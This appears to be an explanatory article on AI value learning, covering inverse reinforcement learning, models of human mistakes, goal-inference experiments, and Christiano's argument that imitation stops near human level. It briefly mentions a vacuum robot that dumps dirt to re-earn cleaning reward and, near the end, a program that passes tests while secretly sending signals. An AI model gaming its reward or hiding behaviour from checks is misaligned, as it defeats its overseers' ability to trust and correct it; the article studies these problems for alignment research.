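# Learning human values from models of human reasoning, and the limits of imitation

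## What it means to learn a person's values from a model of the person

Value learning tries to have an AI system infer what people want from evidence about them, without needing a full description. The evidence can be what people do, what they say, or how they choose between options. Value learning is part of AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as people intend.

Researchers try to have machines learn values because writing the goal down tends to fail. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Larger goals, such as happiness, are even harder to specify. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Petersen (2020) notes in *Machines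 learning values* that philosophers cannot agree on how to paraphrase happiness in other abstract words, let alone in terms a computer can use. When a task is too complicated to program, engineers usually let the machine learn it, and Petersen thinks this is probably the best hope for values too.

People can often tell what a friend wants by watching them choose, hesitate and complain, even when the friend keeps failing to get it. One hope is that a machine with a good enough model of how people think, including how they work out what others want, might infer their values from it and act on those values with more patience and foresight than people have. The main difficulty is that an accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes along with everything else.

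### A doughnut on the way home

Suppose a man says he wants to lose weight, then buys a doughnut from a bakery he passes on his way home from work. A machine has months of records of such remarks and purchases, including these.

The machine could use the record to predict him. A baker deciding how many doughnuts to fry on a Thursday only needs to know how likely this man and people like him are to buy one. His diet matters to the baker only to the extent that it changes that likelihood.

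It could also copy him. A shopping assistant that does whatever he would do will order the doughnut at ten to six, even on an evening when he is stuck at his desk and would later be glad to have missed it.

Or the machine could try to infer what he wants and help him get it. The right action is then no longer obvious, because the same purchase fits several explanations. Perhaps he meant the remark and the purchase was a lapse, in which case helping might mean suggesting a different street. Perhaps he only talks about losing weight when his doctor is listening. Or perhaps he wants both to lose weight and to eat doughnuts, and one a week is his compromise.

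Helping a person is also different from coming to share their wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and learns that they want coffee. People don't want the robot to want coffee itself. The paper proposes giving the robot a fixed objective, to maximize the human's reward, and letting it improve its estimate of what that reward is.

### The working terms

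A *policy* is a full description of what an agent would do after any sequence of observations. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pictures a person's policy as a lookup table. One row might record that the person buys a doughnut after a bad day at work if the bakery is open, and another that they answer "salad" when asked at breakfast about supper. Nobody has such a table or could store one, but imagining it helps us ask what would remain unknown if prediction were perfect.

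A *reward function* gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is for the agent. A *planner* is the process, including any errors and biases, that turns a reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. R contains what the man cares about, while p contains his foresight, his forgetfulness and his weakness for the smell of frying. A *mistake model* describes how his choices depart from what would serve his values, so it describes the part of the planner that a helpful machine should not reproduce.

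Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, works through nearly the same case with numbers. A dieter chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. The model splits his decision-making into two systems, as much of psychology does. System 1 is fast and automatic, and its reward is 1 for the doughnut and 0 for the smoothie. System 2 is slow and deliberate and takes the diet into account, so its reward is −1 for the doughnut and 1 for the smoothie. The effort of overriding the automatic choice lowers the score by ψ for each unit of system 1 reward lost. For a snack he will eat now, the doughnut scores −1 and the smoothie scores 1 − ψ, so he takes the smoothie only if ψ is 2 or less.

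The man might also choose today what he will eat tomorrow. Both systems discount delayed rewards, system 1 more steeply. If a day's delay multiplies system 1's rewards by 0.6 and system 2's by 0.99, and ψ is 3, the doughnut scores higher for tonight (−1 against −2), but the smoothie scores higher for tomorrow (−0.81 against −0.99). With the same parameters, he therefore eats a doughnut tonight and orders a smoothie for tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, he will switch to the doughnut if he can. A person who maximised one stable reward function, discounting the future at a constant rate, would never reverse himself like this.

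Real people do behave this way around food. The experiment in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* followed 697 low-income Chinese high school students and found a strong bias towards the immediate option for both food and money. The strength of this bias also predicted behaviour outside the experiment, such as drinking and school performance.

In Peysakhovich's model, the man's policy is the pair of choices, his planner is the automatic pull plus the effort of resisting it, and his reward function is system 2's utilities. The modeller chooses that last assignment, and Peysakhovich openly says that using the model to tell help from harm requires assuming that system 2's utility is the person's true utility. Someone who thinks the man picked up his diet from a magazine, and would be happier without it, could call system 2 the mistake, and the man's purchases would be exactly the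 same.

### Copying, inferring and reading minds

*Imitation learning* means training a system to do what a demonstrator would do in the same situation. Here the man is the demonstrator, though engineers would normally pick someone better at the task. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) define it as approximating an expert's policy from a dataset. In the simplest case, the dataset is a list of situations, each paired with the action the expert took. They stress that the imitator is not generally meant to outperform the expert, although they list some methods that try to. An imitator can still be useful because it works when the expert is unavailable and can cope with new situations that resemble the recorded ones.

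Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe ordinary imitation as learning how an expert solves a task, and *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) as learning why. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more. IRL instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Once a machine has the reward function, it can look for a policy that is possibly better than the demonstrator's, including in situations the demonstrator never faced. To infer the reward function, however, the machine needs some idea of the person's planner. The usual assumption is that the person acts optimally, or optimally with a little random noise. On that assumption, if a man keeps buying doughnuts, the machine infers that he likes them and considers no other explanation.

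Peysakhovich tried this on simulated dieters who walk around a small grid with a doughnut on one square and a smoothie on another. He gave the standard method a large number of simulated walks and the dieters' true discount rates. It still assigned the doughnut a positive reward, because dieters who start close to the doughnut eat it, and rational dieters would do that only if they liked it. A designer who trusted this result and had to choose between giving a dieter a doughnut and giving him nothing would give him the doughnut. That would leave the dieter worse off according to the reward function Peysakhovich had built into him. When the method assumed the correct two-system planner instead, it correctly inferred that only system 1 favours doughnuts. The experiment shows that the standard method can make this mistake even with plentiful data, but it doesn't show how often real products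 do, since the dieters were simulated in a world with only two objects.

People seem to do better than the standard method, at least sometimes. *Theory of mind* is people's ability to attribute beliefs, wants and errors to others and to themselves. *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (Jara-Ettinger, 2019) reviews the idea that this ability has the same structure as IRL. On this account, an observer predicts what someone will do by guessing their beliefs and desires and running a mental model of decision-making forward. To infer beliefs and desires from behaviour, the observer inverts the model.

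Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tested people on a version of the doughnut case. Participants saw maps of a character walking to lunch. On one map, the character takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. On another, the character takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the cafe. In one experiment, 120 participants who had already seen the character choose the cafe on earlier days rated possible explanations for these walks. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the first walk and avoiding temptation highest for the second.

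A further 50 participants judged a harder case, in which the character had lunch twice at the doughnut shop and once at the cafe, taking the long route to get there. Of these participants, 54% judged that the character preferred the cafe. With a margin of seven points either way, that is too close to an even split to support much of a conclusion. Still, about half the participants disagreed with a simple count of lunches, which would have favoured the doughnut shop.

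### Predicting a person and knowing what is good for him

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that much of machine learning has confused whether a machine can predict people with whether its predictions reveal what is good for them. They use the term "inversion problem" for any task whose real goal is to infer a mental state that the behavioural data do not record. They compare this to a submarine's sonar, which measures how long a sound takes to come back. Converting that delay into a distance requires the physics of sound in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. They think behavioural data usually need similar interpretation, even when the need isn't apparent.

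In one junk-food example, an imaginary smart pantry restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner cannot resist Doritos, so he compromises by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry replaces the small bags with large ones, then orders more large ones, and he eats them all. The pantry's model predicts his eating very well. More data would improve its predictions, but the model would still not capture his wish to eat fewer Doritos.

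The same gap appears in Facebook's news feed, which ranks posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit which found that the feed ranked posts by friends of another race systematically lower. In India the pattern held between Hindus and Muslims. Yet when the auditors asked users which posts they wanted to see, the users valued the two groups about equally. Two other findings suggest that users were not only giving the respectable answer. The tool that suggests new friends, where users choose more deliberately, did not show the pattern, and in a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Quick, automatic clicks had apparently trained the feed to rank posts in a way that users did not want on reflection.

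Copying an expert has the same problem. A system that learns to read X-rays usually learns from radiologists' recorded diagnoses, because data on the patient's actual condition are rarely available. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. A system that predicts what the radiologist would write will learn from the diagnoses made when tired as well as those made when rested. As of 2023, Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no system for automating medical judgments that corrected for fatigue, and developers typically did not record how long the doctor had been working.

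Even a perfect predictor would not get past these difficulties, as Armstrong and Mindermann show. They assume an observer who already knows the person's entire policy, so watching him further teaches the observer nothing. The observer still has to divide the policy into a planner and a reward function, and they prove that behaviour alone does not determine the division. They compare this to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is, unless one adds a further assumption. They call the addition a *normative assumption*, meaning one that links behaviour to values and that no amount of behavioural data can confirm.

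If the machine believes the man's remark over his purchase because he has said what he wants, it is already using a mistake model. Petersen's account of IRL lets the machine give weight to what people report about themselves, though later evidence can override it. In the discussion under his *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah describes the model behind a similar proposal, which treats everything people do as possibly mistaken except what they say about how they want their lives to go. Shah thinks this is better than most mistake models and could work, but he warns that it is an assumption about humans and might be false. The man may also be wrong about how he wants his own life to go, for example if he chose the diet to please someone he no longer likes.

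When only a doughnut is at stake, a machine could guess or ask the man, and a bad guess would do little harm. Alignment researchers worry about machines that will design cities or run companies on people's behalf, where the same difficulty leaves three questions open. First, would a good enough model of how people reason yield values broad enough to act on in situations that no person has faced, which is what Shah means by ambitious value learning? Second, why does copying people tend to stop near human level, when the hope was to surpass them? Third, if a person's whole set of values is too much to ask for, what narrower target could a machine aim at? It might try to predict which of two suppers the man would pick, or what he would approve of if he saw the plan for the evening before leaving work.

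## From 2000: inferring goals by assuming how people plan

To infer what a person wants from what they do, a machine needs some assumption about how people get from wants to actions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this inference problem to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone watching an optimally run system could recover the cost function it minimises. In the 1970s, economists asked much the same question about people's utility functions.

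Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the question as a machine-learning problem. They used a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available to the person in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward for each state, and a discount factor γ that reduces the value of later rewards. The observer knows everything except the rewards, including what the person does in every state. The observer assumes that the person plans perfectly and looks for rewards that would make this behaviour the best possible.

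The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer of this work, uses driving as an example. An engineer writing a driver's reward function by hand would have to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs, but recorded driving already reflects those weights.

### Why wanting nothing fits everything

Ng and Russell worked out which rewards are consistent with a given policy. Suppose the policy picks action 1 in every state (the numbering is only a label). The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

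(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P₁ and Pₐ contain the probabilities of moving between states under action 1 and action a. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the person collects by following the policy from there. So the condition requires only that the chosen action never lead, on average, to less valuable states than another action would.

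If every reward is zero, every state has a value of zero, so the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds whatever the person did. A man who wants nothing does equally well by buying a doughnut or walking in circles. The condition also holds if all states have the same reward, and if it holds for one set of rewards, it still holds when they are all multiplied by ten.

Ng and Russell call this degeneracy and treat it as a key issue for all their algorithms. They break the tie with two rules of thumb. They prefer rewards under which the observed action beats the next best action by a wide margin, and they prefer small rewards that are zero in most states. These rules exclude the man who wants nothing, but they are preferences for a clear and simple answer and add no evidence about the person. The preference for few rewards suited one of their test worlds, where only one state carried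 a reward, but there is little reason to expect a person's wants to be so sparse.

### Allowing for slips

People also don't plan perfectly. A man who faces the same choice every evening and buys a doughnut on seven evenings out of ten is not a perfect planner, unless he is exactly indifferent. The usual way to account for this is the noisy-choice model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value). The value includes the action's later consequences as well as its immediate reward, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If the doughnut is worth 1 more to him than going without, he buys it half the time when β is 0, 73% of the time when β is 1, and 95% of the time when β is 3. As β grows without limit, his choices approach those of a perfect planner.

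With this model, we can learn from how often he buys. If he buys on 73% of evenings, β times the difference in value must be 1. But we can't determine either number from his purchases alone, because he may like doughnuts a little and choose reliably, or like them a lot and choose erratically. Ramachandran and Amir addressed this kind of uncertainty in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Their method combines prior knowledge with the person's actions and returns a probability for each possible reward function rather than a single answer.

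Even an observer who knows β exactly cannot fully determine the rewards from behaviour, and Cao and colleagues calculated how much remains unknown. They let rewards depend on both the state and the action, so a world with ten states and three actions has 30 unknown rewards. The three action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy provides only two independent numbers per state, or 20 in total. That leaves ten free numbers, the values of the states. Whatever values the observer chooses for them, some set of rewards will produce exactly the observed behaviour. For example, a man who walks towards the bakery every evening may want a doughnut or may enjoy walking down that street.

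To separate the two, the observer needs to see him under different conditions. If the bakery moves and he still takes the old street, he probably liked the street. Cao and colleagues prove that behavior in two sufficiently different environments, or in suitable cases under two different discount rates, determines the rewards up to an added constant, which doesn't affect choices.

The proof assumes that the person plans as the noisy-choice model describes, in both environments and for the same rewards. In practice, such models are always somewhat wrong, which researchers call misspecification. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact conditions for how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred rewards go wrong. The ambiguity that Cao and colleagues resolve is the easier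 problem because more varied data can reduce it, whereas an error in the assumed planner remains however much data the observer collects.

### Goals in a maze

Psychologists reached almost the same mathematics from the opposite direction. Jara-Ettinger's review describes people's reading of each other as a form of IRL, and an early quantitative test of that idea came from Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They propose that an observer expects others to pursue their goals more or less efficiently, and runs that expectation backwards using Bayes' rule:

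P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The first factor on the right is the noisy-choice planner, which gives the probability that someone with this goal would have moved as they did. The second is the observer's prior, or how likely each goal seemed before the observer saw any movement.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched a small circle travel across a grid towards one of three marked goals, A, B or C, with a wall in the way. The cover story described the circle as an intelligent alien. The film paused at chosen points, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In some films the wall had a gap. When the circle went around a wall with a gap, participants thought B less likely than when it went around a solid wall, because a circle bound for B would have gone through the gap.

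Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with four models. The simplest assumes one fixed goal and treats every detour as noise. Another allows the goal to change along the way, and a third keeps the final goal fixed but allows a stop before it. The fourth is a crude rule that ignores the earlier path and takes the goal to be whatever the circle has just moved towards.

In a second experiment, also with 16 people, participants saw the whole path and then judged what the circle's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four journeys by the same alien and judged whether, from a new starting place, it would take a direct route or one with a bend. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' average judgments.

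| Assumption about the goal | Judging during the journey | Judging in hindsight | Predicting a new journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed goal, possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The crude rule does surprisingly well in the first experiment. All four models give similar answers on most paths, and the crude rule's serious errors come from a few trials in which the latest step was ambiguous and only the earlier route revealed the goal. On those trials people took the earlier route into account, as the planning models do. The third experiment gives stronger evidence for planning. Participants who had seen the alien pass through the same out-of-the-way square from several starting points expected it to go there again, and they were more confident when the detour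 was larger. Only the model that allows for a stop on the way to the goal reproduced this pattern.

No single model fit best in all three experiments, and the best-fitting β also varied. For the changing-goal model it was 2 in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second, and for the model with a stop it was 5 in the third. Baker and colleagues think the 0.5 is partly due to the instructions, which told participants in the second experiment that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide. But the fixed-goal model also had a best-fitting β of 0.5 in the first experiment, because it could account for detours only with a low β. The fitted β compensates for whatever the rest of the model leaves out, so a low value may reflect the modeller's ignorance more than the person's unreliability.

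### Writing the weakness into the planner

Random noise doesn't describe the doughnut buyer's lapses well, because they all go the same way. Evans and colleagues therefore built two specific weaknesses into the planner.

One weakness is false belief, as when a man sets out for a noodle shop without knowing it has closed. The other is hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means a steeper discount for delay. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, which produces reversals like those of Peysakhovich's dieter. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

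The planner can also be naive or sophisticated. A naive planner thinks his future self will weigh things as he does now, so he takes the short road past the doughnut shop and gives in when he gets there. A sophisticated planner foresees that he would give in and takes a longer road. The algorithm uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each combination of utilities, beliefs, type, discount strength and noise, given the route.

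As an invented example, suppose the doughnut gives the man a pleasure of 4 when he eats it and a health harm of 6 one step later, and k is 1. At the counter, he feels the pleasure in full but discounts the harm to 6/(1+1) = 3. He feels a net gain of 1, so he buys the doughnut. From far enough away, the discounted harm is greater than the discounted pleasure.

| Steps until he could eat it | Pleasure feels like | Health cost feels like | Net |
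|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

Suppose the observer knows the health cost and wants to infer the pleasure. Using a model without the bias, the observer would conclude from the purchase that the man gets at least 6 of pleasure, so the doughnut is worth its cost. If the model includes the bias, the purchase implies only that the pleasure exceeds 3. The pleasure could be 4, the true figure, which leaves him 2 worse off, or 7, which would leave him better off, so the observer can't tell from the purchase alone whether he should have bought the doughnut.

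A fork in the road three steps before the bakery would help to settle it. Suppose he takes a longer road that avoids the bakery when that road is open, and otherwise walks past the bakery and buys a doughnut. If the pleasure were 7, he would look forward to the doughnut from any distance and never go out of his way to avoid it. The detour makes sense only if the pleasure feels smaller than the cost at the fork, which puts the pleasure below 4.8. His purchases put it above 3, so the doughnut leaves him between 1.2 and 3 worse off. He also has to find the extra walk only a small nuisance, since with a pleasure of 4 he gains just 0.2 by avoiding the shop.

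This inference assumes that he takes the longer road because of the bakery, but he might like the road itself or want to post a letter along the way. The inference also makes a normative assumption, much like the one Peysakhovich made about system 2. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted utilities as the person's preferences, so they count discounting as part of how he plans rather than what he values.

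Some ambiguity about the reward function remains even when the planner is known. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) treats a planner as a function from reward functions to policies. A learner who knows that function can find a reward function that would have produced the observed policy, but other reward functions might have produced it too, and the learner cannot tell from the behaviour which is the right one.

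Evans and colleagues then checked the algorithm's inferences against people's. The participants who explained the two roads by temptation had already seen the character choose the vegetarian cafe. In a further experiment without that background, 31 people explained the short road and 40 explained the long one in their own words. They mentioned temptation less often than more ordinary explanations, such as that the character didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop, or was heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the cafe. For both roads, the algorithm's three most probable explanations were the same as the participants' three most common ones. The algorithm ranked temptation lower because temptation explains the route only if the cafe is better than the doughnut by just the right amount.

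In the case with two doughnut lunches and one cafe lunch, 54% of participants thought the character preferred the cafe, and the algorithm gave this a probability of 59%. That probability rises if the prior makes very noisy behaviour less likely. A model that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that the character prefers doughnuts and treats the long walk to the cafe as noise.

### Planners that cannot see far ahead

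A person with sound beliefs and no temptation can still fail by not thinking far enough ahead. In a puzzle with gems behind locked doors, a player may use their only key on the nearest door and then find another locked door behind it. A planner that is perfect except for random errors would rarely do that, so a model that assumes such a planner tends to infer that the player wanted something else.

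*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2020) addressed this by modeling a person as a planner who searches a limited way ahead, acts on the best partial plan found, and plans again when that plan runs out. A player who wastes a key may therefore still have wanted the gem behind the second door, but not looked far enough ahead. The method recovered goals from failed and roundabout attempts more accurately than Bayesian IRL did. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary et al., 2021) added two more kinds of error, confusing the goal with something similar and carrying out a good plan clumsily. In a gem puzzle and a block-stacking task, its model matched people's guesses about goals better than the alternatives tested.

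In all of this work, researchers had to identify each bias in advance and write it into the model. Any bias they left out ends up in β or, worse, in the reward function, so in 2019 other researchers began trying to learn people's mistakes from data.

### Two people and a burrito

In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) apply the same method to what people infer about each other's relationships. In their example, Alice and Bob buy one burrito from a food truck and take turns biting it. An ordinary inverse-planning model infers that they both wanted a burrito. Most people would also infer that they are a couple or close friends.

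The new model's planner also tries to avoid social discomfort. A joint action has a reward, a physical effort and a discomfort, which equals the action's riskiness multiplied by (1 − I) raised to some power, where I is the pair's intimacy. With a riskiness of 5 and a power of 1, biting the same burrito causes a discomfort of 4.5 for two colleagues with an intimacy of 0.1, but only 0.5 for a couple with an intimacy of 0.9. If the colleagues do it anyway, they must have been very hungry or far from a knife.

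Older experiments gave the model a fixed set of possible actions. Chen and colleagues instead had participants read short everyday stories in which the two characters could have done many things. A language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, proposed what else the characters might have done and scored each option for effort, risk and how well it met the goal. The planning model then did the inference.

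Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, people reasoned much as the model predicts. They took sharing as stronger evidence of hunger when the relationship was formal, and as weaker evidence of intimacy when the pair badly wanted the food or had no easy way to divide it. The model's predictions correlated with average judgments at about 0.99 in all three studies, nearly as high as the correlation between two halves of the participants. A version without the discomfort term could not infer the relationship at all. Weights fitted on the food stories also predicted judgments about sweaty towels, shared sleeping bags and unlocked phones, with a correlation of 0.977, which makes it less likely that the researchers had merely tuned the model to food.

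These are correlations between averages, which hide disagreement among participants, and the food stories all have American settings. The model also treats the pair as a single planner with shared wants. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out cases where one person goes along reluctantly or without consenting. A machine meant to help people would do the most harm by misreading those cases.

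### What a match with human judgment is evidence of

All of these psychological experiments score a model by how closely it agrees with people. High agreement is good evidence that the model captures how people attribute goals, but little evidence that the attributions are right. For example, Alice and Bob exist only in a story, so nobody could check whether they are really a couple.

In one of the maze films, the best model earned a high score for a wrong answer. Baker and colleagues drew each path by first picking the circle's goal and then picking a route around the wall or through its gap. In this film they picked B and sent the circle the long way round. Participants reasonably thought that a circle bound for B would have used the gap, so early on they favoured the other goals. The model did the same, and when the circle finally turned towards B, it inferred that the circle had changed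 its goal, although the experimenters had set the goal as B from the start.

The lunches raise a similar problem. Evans and colleagues' participants split almost evenly, so if the character had a preference at all, many of them got it wrong. An algorithm that gives a probability of 59% matches the participants as a group, but a designer still can't tell which participants to believe. Evans and colleagues list finding a standard other than human judgment as one of their priorities for further work. Others have since debated whether the way people interpret each other could itself serve as the standard.

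## 2014 to 2016: the argument that a perfect model of a person yields only imitation

The goal-inference experiments used small worlds, a few dozen participants and simple planners, and more data and faster computers might fix some of their shortcomings. In a series of blog posts from the mid-2010s, Christiano asked what would remain unsolved if data and computing power were unlimited.

He started from a plan he found particularly promising, in which a system watches what its user says and does, infers what the user wants, and helps achieve it, asking questions along the way. Researchers can already build simple versions of such systems, and the progress they make in each domain gives a fairly clear sign of whether control over AI is keeping pace with its capabilities. But the plan assumes that a person is an imperfect version of a rational agent, with real values that a machine could separate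 from the imperfections.

To isolate that assumption, Christiano posed the "easy goal inference problem," a version of ambitious value learning with all the practical obstacles removed. The machine has unlimited computing power and the person's complete policy, given as the lookup table described earlier. It must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants."

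Christiano thought the problem was wide open, and very hard even for a person making simple decisions in a toy universe. He expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of people and good copies of experts, so he wanted to know what else alignment would need. He thought enough progress in cognitive science might answer the question, but was much more likely to show that the question was never well defined.

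He accepted that goal inference works in narrow domains. A person driving somewhere behaves almost rationally, and a simple account of their errors is about right. He doubted that the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company, where decisions have consequences far outside any simple domain.

### Why the most accurate model is a copy

A learning system needs a score to improve on, and a model of a person is usually scored on how accurately it predicts what the person does. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans point out in a companion post that machine learning is good at predicting signals it can observe but less useful for inferring variables it cannot. What a person wants is one of these unobserved variables. Much of machine learning is also imitation, though it isn't always called that. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, notes that object recognition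 systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators.

Suppose the man from the earlier sections buys a doughnut on seven evenings out of ten, and each doughnut leaves him 2 units worse off by his own values. A shopping assistant buys one for him with probability q. To score the assistant only on how accurately it predicts him, we can take the logarithm of the probability it gave to what he actually did each evening, and average over many evenings.

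| Assistant's chance of buying (q) | Average prediction score | Average effect on the man |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.76 | −1.8 |
| 0.7 | −0.61 | −1.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.0 |
| 0.1 | −1.64 | −0.2 |
| 0 | −∞ | 0 |

The prediction score is highest at 0.7, the man's own rate. An assistant that buys on only one evening in ten would help him much more but predict him much worse. The most helpful assistant never buys, so it gives zero probability to something he often does and gets the worst possible score.

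The same holds for any policy. Write π for the person's policy and π̂ for the copy's. In each situation, the copy's average score falls short of the best possible score by

D(π‖π̂) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π̂(a))

where the sum runs over the actions a that the person might take. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, so with unlimited data the best-scoring copy has π̂ = π in every situation the person meets.

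Now put the copy in the person's place. It takes each action with the same probability as the person would, so every possible course of events is exactly as likely as before. For any function U that gives each course of events a score, the expected scores are therefore equal:

E[U | copy] = E[U | person]

U could measure profit, health or the man's true values, even if nobody has written those values down. A nearly perfect copy can score only slightly higher than the man on average. If U runs from 0 to 1, and no event's probability differs by more than 0.01 between the copy and the man, their expected scores differ by at most 0.01.

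This equality also guarantees that the copy does no worse than the person, whatever the person values. Christiano's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* describes a "conservative" learner that tries to do at least as well as the expert according to every preference function in some large class. If the class contains every possible preference, only an exact copy qualifies, because any other policy makes some course of events less likely than the expert would and so does worse according to a preference for that course of events alone. A "liberal" learner instead tries to work out the expert's actual goals and pursue them, which may lead it to behave quite differently. It can do better than the expert, but only by relying on assumptions about the expert's preferences and limitations.

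A machine that infers a reward function can still be limited to the expert's level of performance. A method that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004 infers a reward function but uses it only to match the expert's behaviour. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano observes that this method will never outperform the expert. It will also reproduce every quirk of the demonstration that its linear measurements can detect.

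### What the table leaves out

A machine can do better than the person only by departing from the lookup table, and it needs a model of the person's mistakes to determine where. Christiano therefore calls this error model "the main affair" of inverse reinforcement learning.

The table can't supply a model of the man's mistakes. It predicts everything he says and does whether we treat his purchases or his remarks about his diet as the mistake, so we can't use its accuracy to choose between mistake models. The next section covers Armstrong and Mindermann's proof of this.

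Asking him adds no information, because the table already contains his answers, including those he would give on another day or to a differently worded question.

Christiano doubted that researchers could write the mistake model by hand. The models available to him mostly added random noise to good decisions, whereas he thought human decisions come from a complicated mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped. He thought the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which is not the goal someone would need to know to help a person. He also thought that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be about as hard as describing human behaviour in full. When something is too complicated to write down, engineers normally learn it from data, but a mistake model learned that way would again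 be scored by its accuracy.

This is Christiano's judgment about how hard the task is, and he offers no proof. A partial mistake model can also be useful. If a hospital trained a system only on reports that the tired radiologists described earlier had written at the start of their shifts, an exact copy should do better than their average. The hospital can check the assumption that they make more mistakes when tired, because some patients later have operations or further tests that reveal what was wrong. Nobody can check in the same way whether a city planner was mistaken to prefer parks to parking.

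### Faster copies and better-equipped people

The cap limits how good the copy's decisions are, given the same situations and resources, but not its speed, its cost, or how many copies run at once. *Just Imitate Humans?*, a post on an alignment forum, asks whether a large number of fast human imitators could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. A thousand copies of a competent engineer might finish in a day work that would take her years, even if none of their decisions were better than hers. Imitators can also outperform their demonstrators in some circumstances, for instance by averaging out random mistakes, and a later section covers the evidence.

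The designer can also choose a better demonstrator. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) consider a system whose objective is to do what a trusted human would have done, given some time to think about it. They argue that if the system optimised this objective correctly, the outcome would be no worse than if the trusted human had had the system's capabilities.

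Christiano's main proposal was to imitate a person who has AI assistants. He called it bootstrapping, and it works in rounds:

1. The system learns to imitate the person working alone.
2. The person does harder tasks with several copies of that system as assistants.
3. The system learns to imitate the person and assistants together, and the improved system supplies the assistants for the next round.

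In each round the system still only imitates, but it imitates something more capable than before. For chess, Christiano suggests that a player might want assistants to evaluate moves and pick out the key considerations. The player would then demonstrate those subtasks as well as the moves, so that the next assistants could learn them. In *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, the person rates the system's proposed actions instead of demonstrating what to do, and can consult the system while rating them. A later section covers systems that aim at such ratings.

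Christiano suspected that bootstrapping could make full use of the available AI abilities, but called this a big open question. He noted that in some domains it would reduce to ordinary reinforcement learning with an unnecessary and expensive human in the loop. A convincing demonstration would have to show that the human contributes enough to justify the cost. When Christiano and Amodei later described a version of the idea for OpenAI, called iterated amplification, they said they had explored it only in a preliminary way.

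### Whether errors grow over the rounds

The main objection to bootstrapping is that no real copy is exact, and each round builds on the errors of the last. The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies.

Yudkowsky found exact imitation attractive because it would avoid a problem with training a system by its results. Suppose we ask a system for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. We can easily test whether the program solves the cube, but not whether it does anything else, such as secretly sending phone signals. An exact imitation of an honest programmer would write a program with nothing hidden in it, because the programmer would.

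Whether an inexact copy is safe depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a copy that behaved exactly like Christiano but with an IQ five points lower. A copy that could only pass for human in conversation would offer no protection, because it could hide anything that people can't detect. In later rounds, the system copies a group that already contains inexact copies. The scheme would interest him in practice only if both the copies and the copies of copies preserved the goodness of the people imitated.

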